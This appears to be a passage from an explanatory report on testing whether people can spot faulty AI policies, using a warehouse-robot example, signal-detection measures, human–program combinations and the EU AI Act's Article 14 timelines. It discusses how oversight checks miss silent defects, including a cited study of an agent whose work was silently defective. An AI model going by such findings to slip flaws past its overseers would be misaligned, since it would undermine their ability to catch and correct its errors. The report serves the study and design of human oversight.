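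The sound policies should include cases that look like faults but aren't. Some crossings should have two equally good directions, and some robots should take an odd detour because a corridor is blocked. Without such cases, participants could report every small action gap and never raise a false alarm.

Both versions of the display must also contain the same information at the same precision. A bar 100 pixels long can show about 100 different values and a colour scale may have 256, so the researcher could round every value to one of 50 steps in both versions. A legend or a search filter must appear in both versions or in neither.

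Participants shouldn't know which fault to expect. Each can use both displays, half starting with one and half with the other, as long as nobody sees the same policy twice. For every policy, they say whether it is flawed, point to the flaw, give a reason and rate their confidence. The location and reason matter because someone can correctly call a policy flawed by luck. Chen and colleagues checked for this and found that 98% of their models' correct detections named the requirement that the recommendation had broken.

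In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. When they missed a silent defect, they were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and others had the evidence but misread it. A better chart might help people who misread the evidence, but it can't help people who never look at it.

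Testers should report the hit rate separately for each kind of fault. Suppose a test has four kinds in equal numbers, and people catch 95% of the first three but only 35% of the fourth. The overall hit rate is 80%, the same as for display A, so readers can't tell from it that people missed most faults of the fourth kind. The false-alarm rate is harder to split because a sound policy has no fault to classify, but participants' stated reasons show which look-alikes they mistook for faults.

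To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in $d'$ between displays A and B, a researcher needs about 420 answers on flawed policies and 420 on sound ones for each display. That is 1,680 answers, or 42 people who each judge 40 policies. In practice the study would need somewhat more, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Scoring each kind of fault separately would multiply the number needed.

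A test with equal numbers of flawed and sound policies measures $d'$ efficiently but poorly estimates the criterion people apply in real use. A second, longer session with few faults would estimate it better. If only 1% of policies are flawed, 500 policies contain just five flawed ones, so 5% or 10% may be the lowest practical share to test.

The evidence on whether planting faults during real work keeps operators alert is discouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. In the warehouse, the screen would also have to reveal each planted fault as soon as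 the operator responds, or someone might stop a robot that is working properly.

### When a program should do the checking

A program should do the check instead of a person when the rule is exact and the program has the data to apply it. An estimate of 600 in the warehouse is certainly wrong, so a program can flag it and nobody needs to look for it in a heatmap. A program can also follow the chosen actions until a state repeats without a delivery, which would catch the robot that shuttles between crossings A and B.

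Other rules need a cut-off, such as an action gap below 5. Cut-offs produce false alarms, which can make people worse at the task. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people worked with an automated target detector that raised many false alarms. Their sensitivity was lower with the detector than in one of the blocks where they worked without it, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

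A program can't apply a rule that nobody has written, so if the designers forgot to penalise falls, a person has to notice that the robots are falling down the stairs.

A numerical example shows the case for keeping both. Suppose a program compares estimates with recorded returns and flags 60% of flawed policies and 1% of sound ones, while an engineer uses display A. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best way to work with such an alarm is to apply a lenient criterion when it has gone off and a stricter one when it hasn't. The table applies this to the warehouse, again with 1% of policies flawed and a miss counted as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. In the last arrangement, the engineer and the program assess each policy separately, and a second engineer settles any disagreement.

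| Arrangement | Hits | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 80% | 20% | 4% |
| Program alone | 60% | 1% | 38% |
| Engineer with two criteria | 85% | 9% | 8% |
| Separate judgements, second engineer breaks ties | 83% | 4% | 16% |

Both combinations produce more hits and fewer false alarms than the engineer alone. The second engineer would have to look at about a fifth of the policies. An engineer who uses two criteria needs no colleague. However, that engineer has to confirm nearly every alarm from the program, rejecting one only when the policy looks clearly sound, and people may find that hard.

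*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgements, using ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people were shown an AI answer that disagreed with their first answer, they switched to it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, which is a $d'$ of only about 0.4 for telling good advice from bad. Accuracy was 4.45 percentage points higher when the person and the AI judged each case separately and another person settled disagreements. This tiebreaker was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

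When the AI was wrong, separate judgements were right about 12 percentage points less often than people with advice, which is a weakness for oversight. They were still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. The figures in the table also hold only if errors are independent, so they would be wrong if the program missed the same flaws as the people. At the stairwell, the same smooth estimates could mislead the program and both engineers, so the tiebreaker should see recorded runs instead.

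### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have suitable interface tools for oversight, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

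These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The rules generally won't apply to systems already in use by the relevant date until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act's requirements don't apply directly, so a warehouse robot would probably fall under separate machinery rules.

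The article sets no minimum hit rate and recommends no type of chart. Technical standards could specify these, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The German engineering association VDE says EN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, is among those still in development.

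Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check compliance. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseers have had training. An experiment can measure whether overseers detect faulty outputs, but it costs far more and its results may not apply in another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding experiments where compliance remains unclear.

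Displays A and B could both pass the same checklist, because an auditor would find a screen, a trained engineer and a stop button with each. Only a test with planted faults would show that one of them leads engineers to reject half of the sound policies. The manufacturer would still have to decide whether a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% count as effective oversight.
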